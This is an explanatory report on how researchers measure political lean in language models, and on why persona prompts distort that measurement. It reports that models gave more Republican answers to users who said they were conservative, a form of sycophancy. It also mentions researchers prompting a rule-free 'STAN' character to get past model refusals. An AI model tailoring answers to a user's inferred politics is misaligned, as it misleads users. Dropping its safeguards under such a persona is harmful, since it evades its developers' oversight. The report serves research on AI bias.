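# Measuring political lean in language models without persona prompting

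## What is measured, and what a persona is

When language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok answer political questions, their answers often resemble those of one party's supporters more than those of another's. This resemblance is called a partisan lean. Researchers usually measure it with questions from opinion polls, because the fixed answer options let them compare a model's answers with those of real respondents. Some researchers first tell the model to play a role, or persona, such as a Democrat or a Republican. Persona-free measurement asks the questions without that instruction.

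### One question, put in two ways

*Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the study that set out the persona-free approach, includes an item adapted from the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of US voters. The item asks whether one would favour or oppose using the US military to stop people from crossing the border illegally, with five options from "Strongly favor" through "Neither favor nor oppose" to "Strongly oppose". In the direct version, the researcher asks for the model's preference, lists the options and requires it to choose one. In the persona version, the researcher adds a line at the top telling the model to answer as an average Republican would.

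Suppose the model picks "Somewhat oppose" the first time and "Strongly favor" the second. These replies don't contradict each other, because the second is a guess about Republicans, which can be checked against poll data on them. The first is the model's answer when a user asks without mentioning roles, and it doesn't describe any person or group. Peng and colleagues argue that most people use these systems this way. A persona also adds assumptions about what such a person thinks.

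### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from training on a large body of writing. The prompt is everything the model receives before it replies, including the instructions, any framing, the question and the options.

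Many products also begin the conversation with a system prompt, a standing set of instructions from the company. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one that tells the chatbot to give balanced information on political questions and reports that such instructions can change responses substantially. So the same model may answer the border question differently in a consumer app than through the developer interface, which programmers use to send prompts to the model without the app.

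The picking step is partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random. Treat each answer option as a single unit, and let the model give option *i* the probability $p_i$. At temperature $T$ the program draws that option with probability

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the model gives "Somewhat oppose" a probability of 60%, "Neither favor nor oppose" 30% and "Somewhat favor" 10%. At a temperature of 1, it picks the options at those rates. At 0.5, the rates become about 78%, 20% and 2%. As the temperature nears zero, the rate for "Somewhat oppose" approaches 100%, and a researcher can't tell from the answers that the other two options had a combined probability of 40%.

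A single reply is therefore one draw from a distribution, and researchers repeat the same question to see more of it. Peng and colleagues set the temperature to 1.0 wherever a model allowed it and ran each prompt ten times. Ten draws give a rough estimate of the distribution. If the true rate of "Somewhat oppose" replies is 60%, ten runs will produce between four and eight of them about 90% of the time.

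How a model responds to a survey question depends on its stage of training. A base model has only learned to continue text. Given the border question, it may produce an answer, but it may equally produce a sixth option or the next question on the questionnaire. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further, typically on example requests with good replies and on human judgements of which replies are better, so that it treats the question as a request. All 43 models that Peng and colleagues tested were instruction-tuned, as are the chatbots the public uses.

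Developers can use this later training to shape political answers on purpose. Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded its models for responses that fit certain traits, including discussing abortion or gun control without taking sides. An instruction-tuned model's lean therefore depends on both its training text and what the developer rewarded, and the finished model's answers to survey questions cannot show how much each contributed.

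### Lean, ideology, engagement and bias

A model's partisan lean depends on which parties it is compared with. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, autumn 2026) reported on about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Five of the models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok differed from them on migration, crime and gender. The texts were essays, social media posts and similar writing rather than survey answers, so the result does not directly rebut the American studies that find a lean towards Democrats. The same views could also place a model close to Democrats in the United States and near the centre in Sweden.

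Saying that a model has an ideology is a stronger claim than saying it has a partisan lean. It means that the model's answers form a coherent system of beliefs, which political scientists often place on a line from liberal to conservative. Measuring a lean requires only counting matches with each party. A consistent libertarian might side with Democrats on abortion and Republicans on taxes, and so show almost no partisan lean. Peng and colleagues attach labels such as "Center-Left" to scores they compute from party matches, but concede that partisan and ideological terms are not fully interchangeable.

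Other questions concern how much an issue matters rather than whose side to take. Political engagement is how much concern, support, importance or factual accuracy a model's answers express on public issues, scored separately from party. Examples include how worried the answers sound about climate change, on a scale from 1 to 5, and how many serious national problems the model lists. A model's lean does not always predict its engagement. Some models that Peng and colleagues classed as centre-right on the divisive issues fell into the group with the greatest concern about discrimination.

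"Bias" is the word most people use for all of this, and it is the slipperiest. In ordinary speech it adds a judgement that the lean is wrong, and a judgement needs a standard. Peng and colleagues avoid the judgement by defining bias descriptively, as a measurable and systematic tendency in the outputs. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes objectivity as the standard and counts five kinds of departure from it:

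- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side of a question that has several;
- declining to engage without good reason.

On that definition, a model errs equally whether it gives "Somewhat oppose" or "Somewhat favor" as its own view on the border question. Peng and colleagues instead treat the two answers as leaning in opposite political directions. Bias can also be judged by what users perceive. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes work by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, which found that users overwhelmingly see a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it.

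The choice of standard matters most where a question has a correct answer. If one party's supporters are more often right about some matter of fact, an accurate model will match them more closely, and it could remove the lean only by getting the fact wrong. We cannot tell from a lean score alone whether a model is accurate in this way or slanted.

### Who the model plays and who is asking

A prompt can mention a Republican without asking the model to be one. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) begin each survey question with a sentence in which the person asking states their own politics. This is an asker cue, which differs from a persona because the political label describes the person asking rather than the model.

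| Prompt | Text added to the border question | What the answer represents |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | None | The model's answer when nobody has a stated role |
| Persona | "Answer as an average Republican would." | The model's picture of a Republican |
| Asker cue | "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." | The model's answer to a Republican |

A persona, which tells the model whom to play, is easy to confuse with a cue about who is asking, since both put the word "Republican" near the start of the prompt. "As a Republican, what is your view?" could describe either the model or the asker. When answers change under a persona, the model is following instructions. An asker cue doesn't request any change, yet Törnberg and Schimmel found that all six of their models gave more Republican answers to a self-described conservative Republican. They compare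 this with interviewer effects in polling, where people answer differently depending on who they think is interviewing them.

A persona need not be political. When a model refused their direct question, Peng and colleagues prompted it to play "STAN", a character free of the usual rules. STAN has no party but is still a role, so the answers they collected this way are not strictly persona-free.

### Leaning without opinions

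Training can make a model's answers lean even if the model holds no opinions, much as a loaded die lands on six more often than a fair one. If the training text contains more, or more fluent, argument for one side of the border question, continuations that favour that side may become more probable. If human raters preferred replies of a certain tone, later training pushes the model further towards that tone.

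This affects how far the logic of opinion polling applies to models. A pollster treats a person's answer as a sign of an attitude and expects that attitude to show up elsewhere, for instance in the person's vote. Expecting the same of a model requires separate evidence. Törnberg and Schimmel's results are a reason not to assume it, since they conclude that a model's political bias is a profile of responses across different askers rather than a fixed point on a scale. A sentence such as "the model opposes using the military at the border" is best read as shorthand for "under this prompt, the model mostly chose the options that oppose it". The lean may still matter, since the reader gets the same words whether or not there is a belief behind them.

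### Reliability and validity

Survey researchers call a measurement reliable if asking again under the same conditions gives the same answer, and valid if the score means what people say it means. A measurement can be reliable without being valid. For example, a model that always picked the first option on the list would be perfectly reliable, but its score wouldn't measure political lean.

If the aim is to estimate the distribution of a model's sampled answers, reliability requires each option's share to stay steady from one batch of replies to the next. The replies within a batch don't have to be identical.

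Reliability and validity are often confused in practice. Anthropic used one model to grade the political responses of several others, then repeated part of the grading with different models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of samples about whether a pair of responses was even-handed, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic presents this as a validity check, but in survey terms it is evidence of reliability, because two graders that make the same mistake will still agree.

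An election test from October 2026 led to a dispute about validity. Convovo, a research and design studio, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them not to hedge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch story, Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. Results this lopsided would probably be similar in a second run. OpenAI objected that the test used the developer interface and does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. This objection challenges what the percentages measure, not the percentages themselves. The ban on hedging raises a similar doubt, since an ordinary user who didn't impose it might have received no recommendation at all.

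Validity therefore depends on the claim a score is used to support. Repeated answers to the default prompt are good evidence of how a model answers that prompt, but much weaker evidence of what it will write when a conservative user asks for help with a speech.

### Who uses the measurements

Researchers want to know where a model's political lean comes from and whether it varies with the model's size or country of origin. Developers measure their own products. OpenAI runs about 500 prompts on 100 topics and reported bias scores about 30% lower for its GPT-5 models than for their predecessors. Anthropic uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that make opposing political requests. Both chose open-ended tasks over survey questions, and OpenAI objects that multiple-choice tests cover only a small part of everyday use. The press wants rankings and headlines. WOAI's *AI Has An Opinion And It Usually Leans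 Left* (2026) relayed a Washington Post test in which leading models consistently favoured left-leaning arguments. The journalist Maxim Lott runs Lott's Tracking AI, a website that quizzes chatbots every day and charts their results on the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement web quiz.

Governments have more recently taken an interest as buyers. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which directs US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan, and forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

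The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo of 11 December 2025, turned this into purchasing steps. Agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, technical summaries of the model, user guides and a channel for complaints. Agencies that decide they need more can also ask for the results of bias tests. The memo mentions pairs of politically oriented prompts as an example test but prescribes no method or passing score. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and it lapses in December 2027 unless the Office decides otherwise.

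By late 2026 agencies were wording the rules quite differently. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance is mandatory under a Pentagon memo of 20 October, which supplies template contract language to enforce the two principles. By contrast, Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final contract clause from the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" along with the ban on partisan judgements, and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers. The clause also reserves the government's right to run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". It took effect on 19 October, and the law firm Wiley Rein expects formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*).

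The executive order makes an exception for partisan judgements that the user prompts. If a user tells a model to answer as an average Republican, the user has prompted any partisan judgement in the answer, so a persona test can hardly show a violation. A test with the default prompt comes closer, although a lean found that way does not prove that the developer intended it. The order leaves open whether a user who merely mentions being a Republican has "prompted" a Republican answer.

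## What goes wrong when a persona does the measuring

Researchers have often used personas to judge whether a model leans towards a party. This method goes back to one of the first widely reported studies of ChatGPT's politics, where the method's main weakness is easiest to see.

### Comparing a model with its own imitations

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, compared the answers an OpenAI model gave by default with those it gave while imitating a Democrat or a Republican. They used the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, one of which is "The freer the market, the freer the people". The quiz allows four answers, which they coded from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 3 for "strongly agree", and it has no middle option. They worked as follows:

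1. They collected the model's own answer to each statement, and the answers it attributed to an average Democrat and an average Republican.
2. They did this 100 times, shuffling the statements each time.
3. They resampled the 100 answers 1,000 times, a technique called bootstrapping, to estimate the mean answer to each statement in each role.
4. They fitted a straight line relating the 62 default means to the 62 means for each role.

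The line is

$$\text{Default}_i=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{Role}_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where $i$ is a statement and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the line leaves unexplained. If both sets of answers are first put on a common scale, $\beta_1$ is their correlation. A value of 1 means that the default answers rise and fall in step with the role's, −1 means that they move in opposite directions, and 0 means that there is no linear relation.

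ChatGPT's default answers had a correlation of 0.957 with its answers as an average Democrat. The correlation with its answers as an average Republican was −0.118, too small to distinguish from zero. Motoki and colleagues then had the model play radicals, to see whether more extreme partisanship would change the result in the expected way. With a radical Republican the correlation dropped to −0.859. With a radical Democrat it hardly changed, at 0.935, because correlation depends on which statements get more agreement and is little affected by how extreme the answers are. As a placebo test, they had ChatGPT write 62 politically neutral questions, and on those the imitations of both parties correlated strongly with the default answers. In Brazil and the United Kingdom, the default answers correlated strongly with those of imitated supporters of Lula (0.97) and Labour (0.98).

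In AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the study had tested text-davinci-003, an older model than those then running in ChatGPT. The prompt, which they reprinted, listed dozens of statements and asked for the model's choice on each, then an average Democrat's, then an average Republican's. The supposed default answers therefore came from a prompt that named both parties. Another critic, Colin Fraser, swapped the order of the parties and found that the model's "own" opinions now agreed with Republicans most of the time. One plausible reason is that the model tended to repeat the choice it had just written, which would favour whichever party came next.

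Asking every question in a separate session would deal with Fraser's objection but leave a deeper problem, because the model would still supply both the answers and the standard for judging them.

Suppose two models give the same default answer to a statement, an average of 1.2 on the 0-to-3 scale, and Republicans tend to agree with the statement more than Democrats. We ask each model to imitate both parties, and then we assign the model to the party whose imitation is closer to its default answer.

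| | Default | Imitated Democrat | Imitated Republican | Distance to Democrat | Distance to Republican | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Democratic |
| Model B | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Republican |

The models get opposite verdicts only because they picture the parties differently. A user who asked for their views would get the same average answer from both. If the imitations were replaced with poll results in which real Democrats average 0.9 and real Republicans 1.9, both models would be 0.3 from the Democrats and 0.7 from the Republicans, so both would lean Democratic. Other poll results might make both lean Republican, but the two models would still get the same verdict because they answer alike. Motoki and colleagues correlated answers to 62 statements instead of taking the nearer party on one, but their coefficient has the same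 weakness. It would change if a model imitated the parties differently, even if its default answers stayed the same.

They recognized that the method requires accurate imitations, and argued from earlier research that ChatGPT could probably imitate a persona as simple as "Democrat" or "Republican". Their own data give some reason for doubt. On the first statement in their list, the imitated average Republican agreed more strongly (2.41) than the imitated average Democrat (2.01), yet the imitated radical Republican disagreed (0.81). They also had the model play members of various professions, and its soldiers and businessmen did not side with the imitated Republicans as clearly as expected. If the model imitated those professions inaccurately, it may have imitated Republicans inaccurately too.

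A follow-up by Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2025), *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, compared ChatGPT's values with those of the average American and found a mismatch. However, the degree and direction of the political skew in ChatGPT's text and images varied by theme, and a single coefficient for 62 statements cannot show that variation.

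### How well imitated partisans match real ones

We can check a model's picture of the parties against surveys. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, did so with ten questions from the American National Election Studies. One asks people to place themselves between a government health insurance plan, at 1, and private insurance, at 7. The researchers asked models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 to place the Democratic and Republican parties on the same scales. They describe exaggeration with a formula. If real Republicans average $R$ and real Democrats average $D$, with $R$ the higher, the guess about Republicans is

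$$\hat{R}=(1+\gamma)R-\gamma D$$

where $\gamma$ is the amount of exaggeration. With real averages of 5 and 3 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5, the guess is 6. A positive $\gamma$ means that the guesser has the direction right and stretches the gap.

The models often gave a party a more extreme position than its supporters gave themselves. That alone would be weak evidence of exaggeration, since a party can be more extreme than its supporters. But the survey also asked people to place the parties, and the models exaggerated more than those people did. Warning the models about stereotyping reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

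Newer models have the same fault. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, had three models imitate real respondents from three US surveys, based on each person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The imitated Democrats and Republicans stood 1.4 to 2.2 times as far apart as the real ones. Party accounted for 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as it did among real respondents, and imitated members of the same party differed too little from one another. Opinions on issues that are only weakly linked among real people, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated among the imitated respondents.

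GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme of the three on every measure, so the more capable model did not produce more realistic partisans. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-6.1-Sol, which answered all of a respondent's questions in a single call, while the researchers read the other models' answers one item at a time. Answering all the questions together may have encouraged consistency.

Part of the problem is how researchers turn a person into a prompt. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas from the 2020 election survey, with lines such as "You are a strong Democrat" and lists of the groups and politicians each person loved or hated. These personas expressed more hostility between the parties than the survey respondents did. When the researchers put them on a simulated social network, the two parties barely connected. When they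 deleted the love and hate lists, the party and the vote, but kept each persona's ideology and the issues it cared about, ties between the parties came close to those on real Twitter networks. Adding non-political interests did not help.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the cause is salience. A survey records people's positions on every question, including those they never think about, and a persona turns each answer into an instruction that always applies. If they are right, there is no single imitated Republican to compare a model with, because how partisan the character is depends on a few sentences in the prompt.

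Smaller changes to a persona can also matter. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) had models choose between pairs of policies that real adults in Chile, France and Brazil had already judged. Each model received a profile of the person, including their place on a left–right scale given as a bare number. In the main Chilean test, the models picked the same policy as the person 51% to 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They then labelled the ends of the scale "extreme left" and "extreme right" for one model, Qwen3-32B, which changed 28% of its Chilean choices. Without the labels, the policies that divided the model's imitated left from its imitated right correlated negatively (−0.44) with those that divided real Chileans, so a researcher using that version to measure political lean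 would have had left and right roughly reversed. With the labels, the correlation was positive (0.41).

Exaggeration alone need not change the verdict of a comparison like Motoki and colleagues'. In the worked example, model A puts the parties 1.2 points apart when the real gap is 1.0, but it gets the right verdict because the imitated and real midpoints are both 1.4. Model B gets the size of the gap right but the verdict wrong, because it places both parties too low. A correlation also stays the same if the model stretches every answer by the same proportion. The dangerous error is imitating one party less accurately than the other. Motoki and colleagues' charts suggest such an error, since the imitated average Republicans sat nearer the centre of the compass than the imitated Democrats.

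### Trying many characters

Researchers can also test a model with a large cast of characters instead of the average partisan. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) used 200,000 short descriptions from PersonaHub, a collection of machine-written personas such as "a Sri Lankan national-level coach of athletics". Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered all 62 Political Compass statements as each character. They did this three times, once with the description alone, once with "right-authoritarian" added and once with "left-libertarian" added, giving over 260 million answers in total. The quiz converts each set of 62 answers into a position on two axes, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian), each running from −10 to +10.

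With no political label, most characters landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters covered 14% to 35% of the compass, and those with 70 billion or more covered 37% to 49%. Characters with an interest in history tended to land further left, and those in business further right. These results don't estimate what coaches or historians think, because PersonaHub does not represent any population. The researchers present the study as a stress test.

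The label "right-authoritarian" moved every model in the intended direction, but by very different amounts. On the economic axis, Qwen2.5-72B moved 5.55 points to the right and Qwen2.5-7B moved 1.59. The smaller model may be worse at working out what the character would say, or less likely to answer in character, so its smaller shift does not establish a firmer left lean. A model that starts on the left also has more room to move right than left. The size of a shift therefore depends on both a model's lean and how well and how readily it plays a role, and the shift alone cannot separate these.

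Three of the four small models moved right on economics when given the label "left-libertarian." Qwen2.5-7B moved 2.83 points to the right, further than the "right-authoritarian" label had moved it. Anyone who used this model's left-libertarian persona as a left-wing reference point would have had a point to the right of the model's default.

### Roles that fail

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can play political roles at all. They gave eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families no role, a centrist role, or a role from one of the four quarters of the compass. For each combination, they sampled 300 versions of the prompt, varying the language, wording, order of the options and other details. They measured the share of statements on which the model's most probable answer matched the direction the role called for. A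 model that ignored the statements would score 0.50.

The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored about 0.50 in every role and without one. Its default and all its characters sat near the centre of the compass, so a test based on distances would make it look equally close to all of them. The larger models did much better in most roles, but in the Authoritarian-Left role they could play the left half of the character while nearly all failed at the authoritarian half. Without the 1B model, the average score in that role was 0.74 on the economic axis and 0.48 on the social axis. Seven of the eight larger models scored at or below chance on the social axis, and the exception, Gemma 3 27B, scored only 0.53.

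Refusals caused by safety training are unlikely to explain this result. Debevc and colleagues searched the models' written explanations for refusals and found them in 0.04% of cases. The models often gave arguments that suited a socialist. Gemma 3 27B, for example, rejected a statement of racial superiority by appealing to class solidarity, an answer the quiz codes as libertarian. The models may portray the authoritarian left inaccurately, or the quiz's scoring may not match what authoritarian leftists believe. We can't tell which from the experiment. In either case, a difference between a model's default answers and this character's answers is not evidence that the default answers are far from those of real authoritarian socialists.

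The centrist role failed less visibly. Without a role, Gemma 3 27B chose the left or libertarian side on about 70% of the statements. As a centrist, it still did so on 64% of the economic statements and 71% of the social ones, but it answered less strongly. The share of "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" answers fell from around 60% to between 21% and 26%. Because the imitated centrist was mostly a milder version of the default, a researcher who used it as the neutral point would conclude that the default hardly leans either way, no matter how far the default was from real moderates.

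### Putting the model in a story

Some researchers think that questionnaires are too blunt to reveal a model's politics and that a model should have to act on its values. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) uses 20 scenarios that place the model inside a political dispute. In one, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings, and the model writes down what it is thinking and feeling. Next, a privacy group asks it to sue, and it must weigh safety against privacy. Crime then falls, but the model's character gets a warning for a minor infraction and has to state what is non-negotiable. Then the cameras wrongly flag the character as a suspect, and the model must say what it is sacrificing. Finally, it steps out of the role and reflects on its replies.

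Three other models rated each reply from 0 to 20 on ten traits, five counted as liberal and five as conservative. Khetan and Khetan combined the ratings into a score from −100 (fully right) to +100 (fully left). Seven of the eight models they tested scored between 19 and 39. The paper gives three different overall scores for the eighth, Grok (−22.7, −17.84 and −7.81), and the last is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

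The role-play did get firmer answers. On a scale from 0 to 5, the judges rated commitment to a stance at 3.08 after a direct political question and 4.47 during the scenarios. The political scores changed by only 0.61 points on average from the first stage to the last, which suggests that pressure made the models more definite without pushing them to one side. But all four stages are role-play, so we can't tell from this stability what the role itself contributed. Khetan and Khetan concede that they cannot fully separate the model's tendencies from the character's. The models sometimes added to the character themselves. Qwen invented personal details, and Grok and GPT occasionally became religious. The plot may also affect the answers, because by the end of the camera story surveillance has harmed the person the model is playing, and almost any character would object to the cameras.

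The scoring itself leans left. The judges rated a reply written to be balanced 15.5 points to the left, probably partly because of the choice of traits. "Nuanced pragmatism" counts as liberal and "moral certainty" as conservative, so a cautious reply scores further left on any subject. Using the published weights, a reply with the maximum for nuance, the minimum for certainty and a middling rating on everything else would score 18.75, close to the lowest score among the seven left-leaning models. The other models' scores are harder to explain this way, but part of their lean may be a habit of presenting both sides.

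### The case for personas

The best argument for personas is that they show how far instructions can move a model, which is worth knowing even if they don't reveal the model's own view. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis with no role, and Debevc and colleagues moved it to +6.94 with a laissez-faire persona and −7.42 with a Marxist one. A default score doesn't measure that range. The range matters in practice because users can set a standing instruction to answer as a Republican or a Democrat, as AI Snake Oil noted.

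Personas can also help interpret a default score near zero. A model may score near the centre because it consistently gives moderate answers or because its answers don't depend on what the statements mean. If opposite roles move its answers in opposite directions, it must be responding to the content of the statements. Gemma 3 1B failed this check, which is good evidence that its central score did not reflect moderation. This use of personas tests the instrument without assuming that the imitated partisans are realistic.

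Another argument for using a persona is that a model may answer in a role when it would refuse a direct question. When AI Snake Oil asked GPT-4 for its opinions on the 62 statements, GPT-4 declined to give one on 84% of them. A persona can get past these refusals, but so can other methods. Requiring a multiple-choice answer produced a direct response about 80% of the time without a persona. Filling the gaps in a model's default answers with a persona's answers also mixes two different measurements.

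The case for testing with a persona is strongest when the product itself assigns one. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 talked with participants as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The disagreeing versions had a longer instruction to stop the model from becoming too accommodating. The default prompt would be the wrong test for such a system, because participants only meet the model in its role. Testers should still check the persona on the task it will perform. In Debevc and colleagues' experiments, political personas that moved quiz scores by several points had only modest effects on how the same models classified hate speech.

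Defenders can also reply that the caricatures come from crude prompts. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) test whether a model playing a Republican answers as Republicans do or as outsiders imagine they do. They gave models long interview-style life stories, averaging about 2,500 tokens, rather than a label, and then asked how partisans see their own side and the other. The answers came up to 87% closer to those of real partisans than with earlier methods. Bang and colleagues also got more realistic results by giving each imitated person stable departures from the party line, though the errors remained larger than the differences between two samples of real people.

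Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) describe the record of personas in predicting survey answers as mixed in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*. One of the few consistent findings they see is that which details a persona includes matters more than how many. They expect personas to help most on questions that divide people. They reason that where nearly everyone gives the same answer, the model's default is probably already close and a persona adds noise.

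These improvements are valuable to anyone who wants to simulate a population. They are less useful to someone who wants a baseline for measuring a model's lean, because an imitated Republican can only be checked against real ones. A researcher who has real Republicans' answers can compare the model's default answers with them directly, without the imitation. If nobody has asked real people the question, the researcher has only the imitation and no way to check it.

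### Claims a persona design can support

Whether a persona belongs in a design therefore depends on the claim the researcher wants to make.

| Claim | Comparison needed |
|---|---|
| Instructions can move this model to the right | Answers in the role against answers to the default prompt, with several wordings of the role |
| This model pictures Republicans as more extreme than they are | Imitated Republicans against recorded answers from real ones |
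| This model is responding to what the statements say | Answers in opposite roles, with the order of the options varied |
| This product's conservative character gives conservative answers | The product's own instructions, tested on the tasks its users bring |
| This model leans towards Democrats by default | Answers to the default prompt against those of real Democrats and Republicans |

Only the last of these claims is about partisan lean, and it is the one that needs no persona. By this standard, Motoki and colleagues' 0.957 shows only that an older OpenAI model, given a prompt that named both parties with the Democrat first, chose answers close to those it attributed to Democrats. That is a much narrower finding than a bias towards the Democrats. Finding out whether actual Democrats would have chosen those answers requires surveying them.

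## Choosing the questions and the people to compare with

Pollsters have already asked Democrats and Republicans thousands of questions, so researchers seldom need to run a new survey. They can reuse those questions and take the recorded answers as the human benchmark. Choosing a source of questions therefore also determines which people the model is compared with and the year they answered.

### Where the questions come from

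| Source | Purpose | Human benchmark | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| American National Election Studies (ANES) | Academic research on US voters | US respondents, by party | New questionnaires around elections; Peng and colleagues took most of their items from the 2024 pilot |
| American Trends Panel (ATP) | Tracking US opinion by surveying the same people repeatedly | US respondents, by party | Continuing; Törnberg and Schimmel used surveys from 2017 to 2021 |
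| Pew Political Typology | Sorting Americans into political groups by their values | US respondents, though Törnberg and Schimmel used only Pew's scoring key | Pew reissues it every few years |
| World Values Survey | Comparing values across countries | Respondents in many countries | Runs in waves; its joint questionnaire with the European Values Study covers 2017 to 2022 |
| Voting advice questionnaires | Matching voters with parties or candidates | Politicians or parties, not the public | New for each election |
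| Political Compass Test | Placing individual visitors on two axes | None | Online since 2001 without substantial revision |

Survey results are a benchmark only for the question people actually answered. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. If a researcher rewords a question for a model, the human results may therefore no longer be comparable. Earlier questions can also affect answers. In December 2008, 88% of people who had just rated President Bush were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who hadn't. A model given each question alone lacks the context that respondents had.

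Items also go out of date. Peng and colleagues' set includes one question about voting for Donald Trump or Joe Biden and another about voting for Trump or Kamala Harris. Biden left the race in July 2024, and some of the 43 models came out in 2023, so their training text could not have covered the Harris campaign. The human answers in older benchmarks may also be out of date. Törnberg and Schimmel tested their models in April 2026 against respondents from 2017 to 2021. If Republicans have since changed their minds on an issue, a model's distance from today's Republicans will differ from the published distance.

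Voting advice questionnaires stay more current, but their benchmark is different because they compare models with candidates or parties. Before Switzerland's 2023 election, candidates answered 75 questions on the website Smartvote, such as whether the country should have a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared 66 models with 184 of the candidates who won seats. Barmettler left out eight questions because they asked people to divide up a budget, but concedes that left and right often differ most on such matters. Germany has a similar tool, Wahl-O-Mat, which uses the parties' positions as the benchmark. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) pools Wahl-O-Mat questions from elections between 2021 and 2025, which gives 676 for the Christian Democrats.

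Without such pooling, these tools typically offer only 20 to 65 statements, and experts choose them. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) instead uses every motion that the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments voted on in a given period, which gives thousands of items. But it still compares models with politicians, whose views may be much more consistent than the public's. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fewer than 20% of voters held ideologically consistent views.

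Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with members of the US Congress, Supreme Court justices and voters. For voters, they used 46 questions from the 2022 and 2024 Cooperative Election Study, which surveyed 60,000 people each time. Their main results come from persona prompts, which told the models to act as a voter, a judge or a legislator. When they repeated the analysis without roles, their conclusions broadly held.

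### Finding questions that divide the parties

Many poll questions are useless for measuring partisan lean because Democrats and Republicans answer them alike. If 90% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans favour a measure, a model that always favours it is slightly closer to the Democrats, but sampling error in the poll could reverse which party is closer. If 80% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans favour it, the same answer puts the model clearly closer to the Democrats.

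The headline result can depend heavily on how far apart Democrats and Republicans are on the questions chosen. Across all 1,540 of Törnberg and Schimmel's ATP items, their six models were closer to Democrats on 57% to 63%. On the 293 items where the party gap exceeded 0.2 on their scale, the range was 75% to 82%. The midpoints of these ranges imply that the models were closer to Democrats on about 56% of the other 1,247 items, which is close to half. Both reported ranges are correct, but someone who saw them in two separate studies might think that one set of models leaned much further left. Researchers should therefore choose the cut-off for the party gap from the human answers alone, before they see the model's, and report it.

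Researchers also need to decide who counts as a partisan. Törnberg and Schimmel's groups include people who only lean towards a party. Restricting the benchmark to strong partisans would probably widen the gaps and change which items pass the cut-off.

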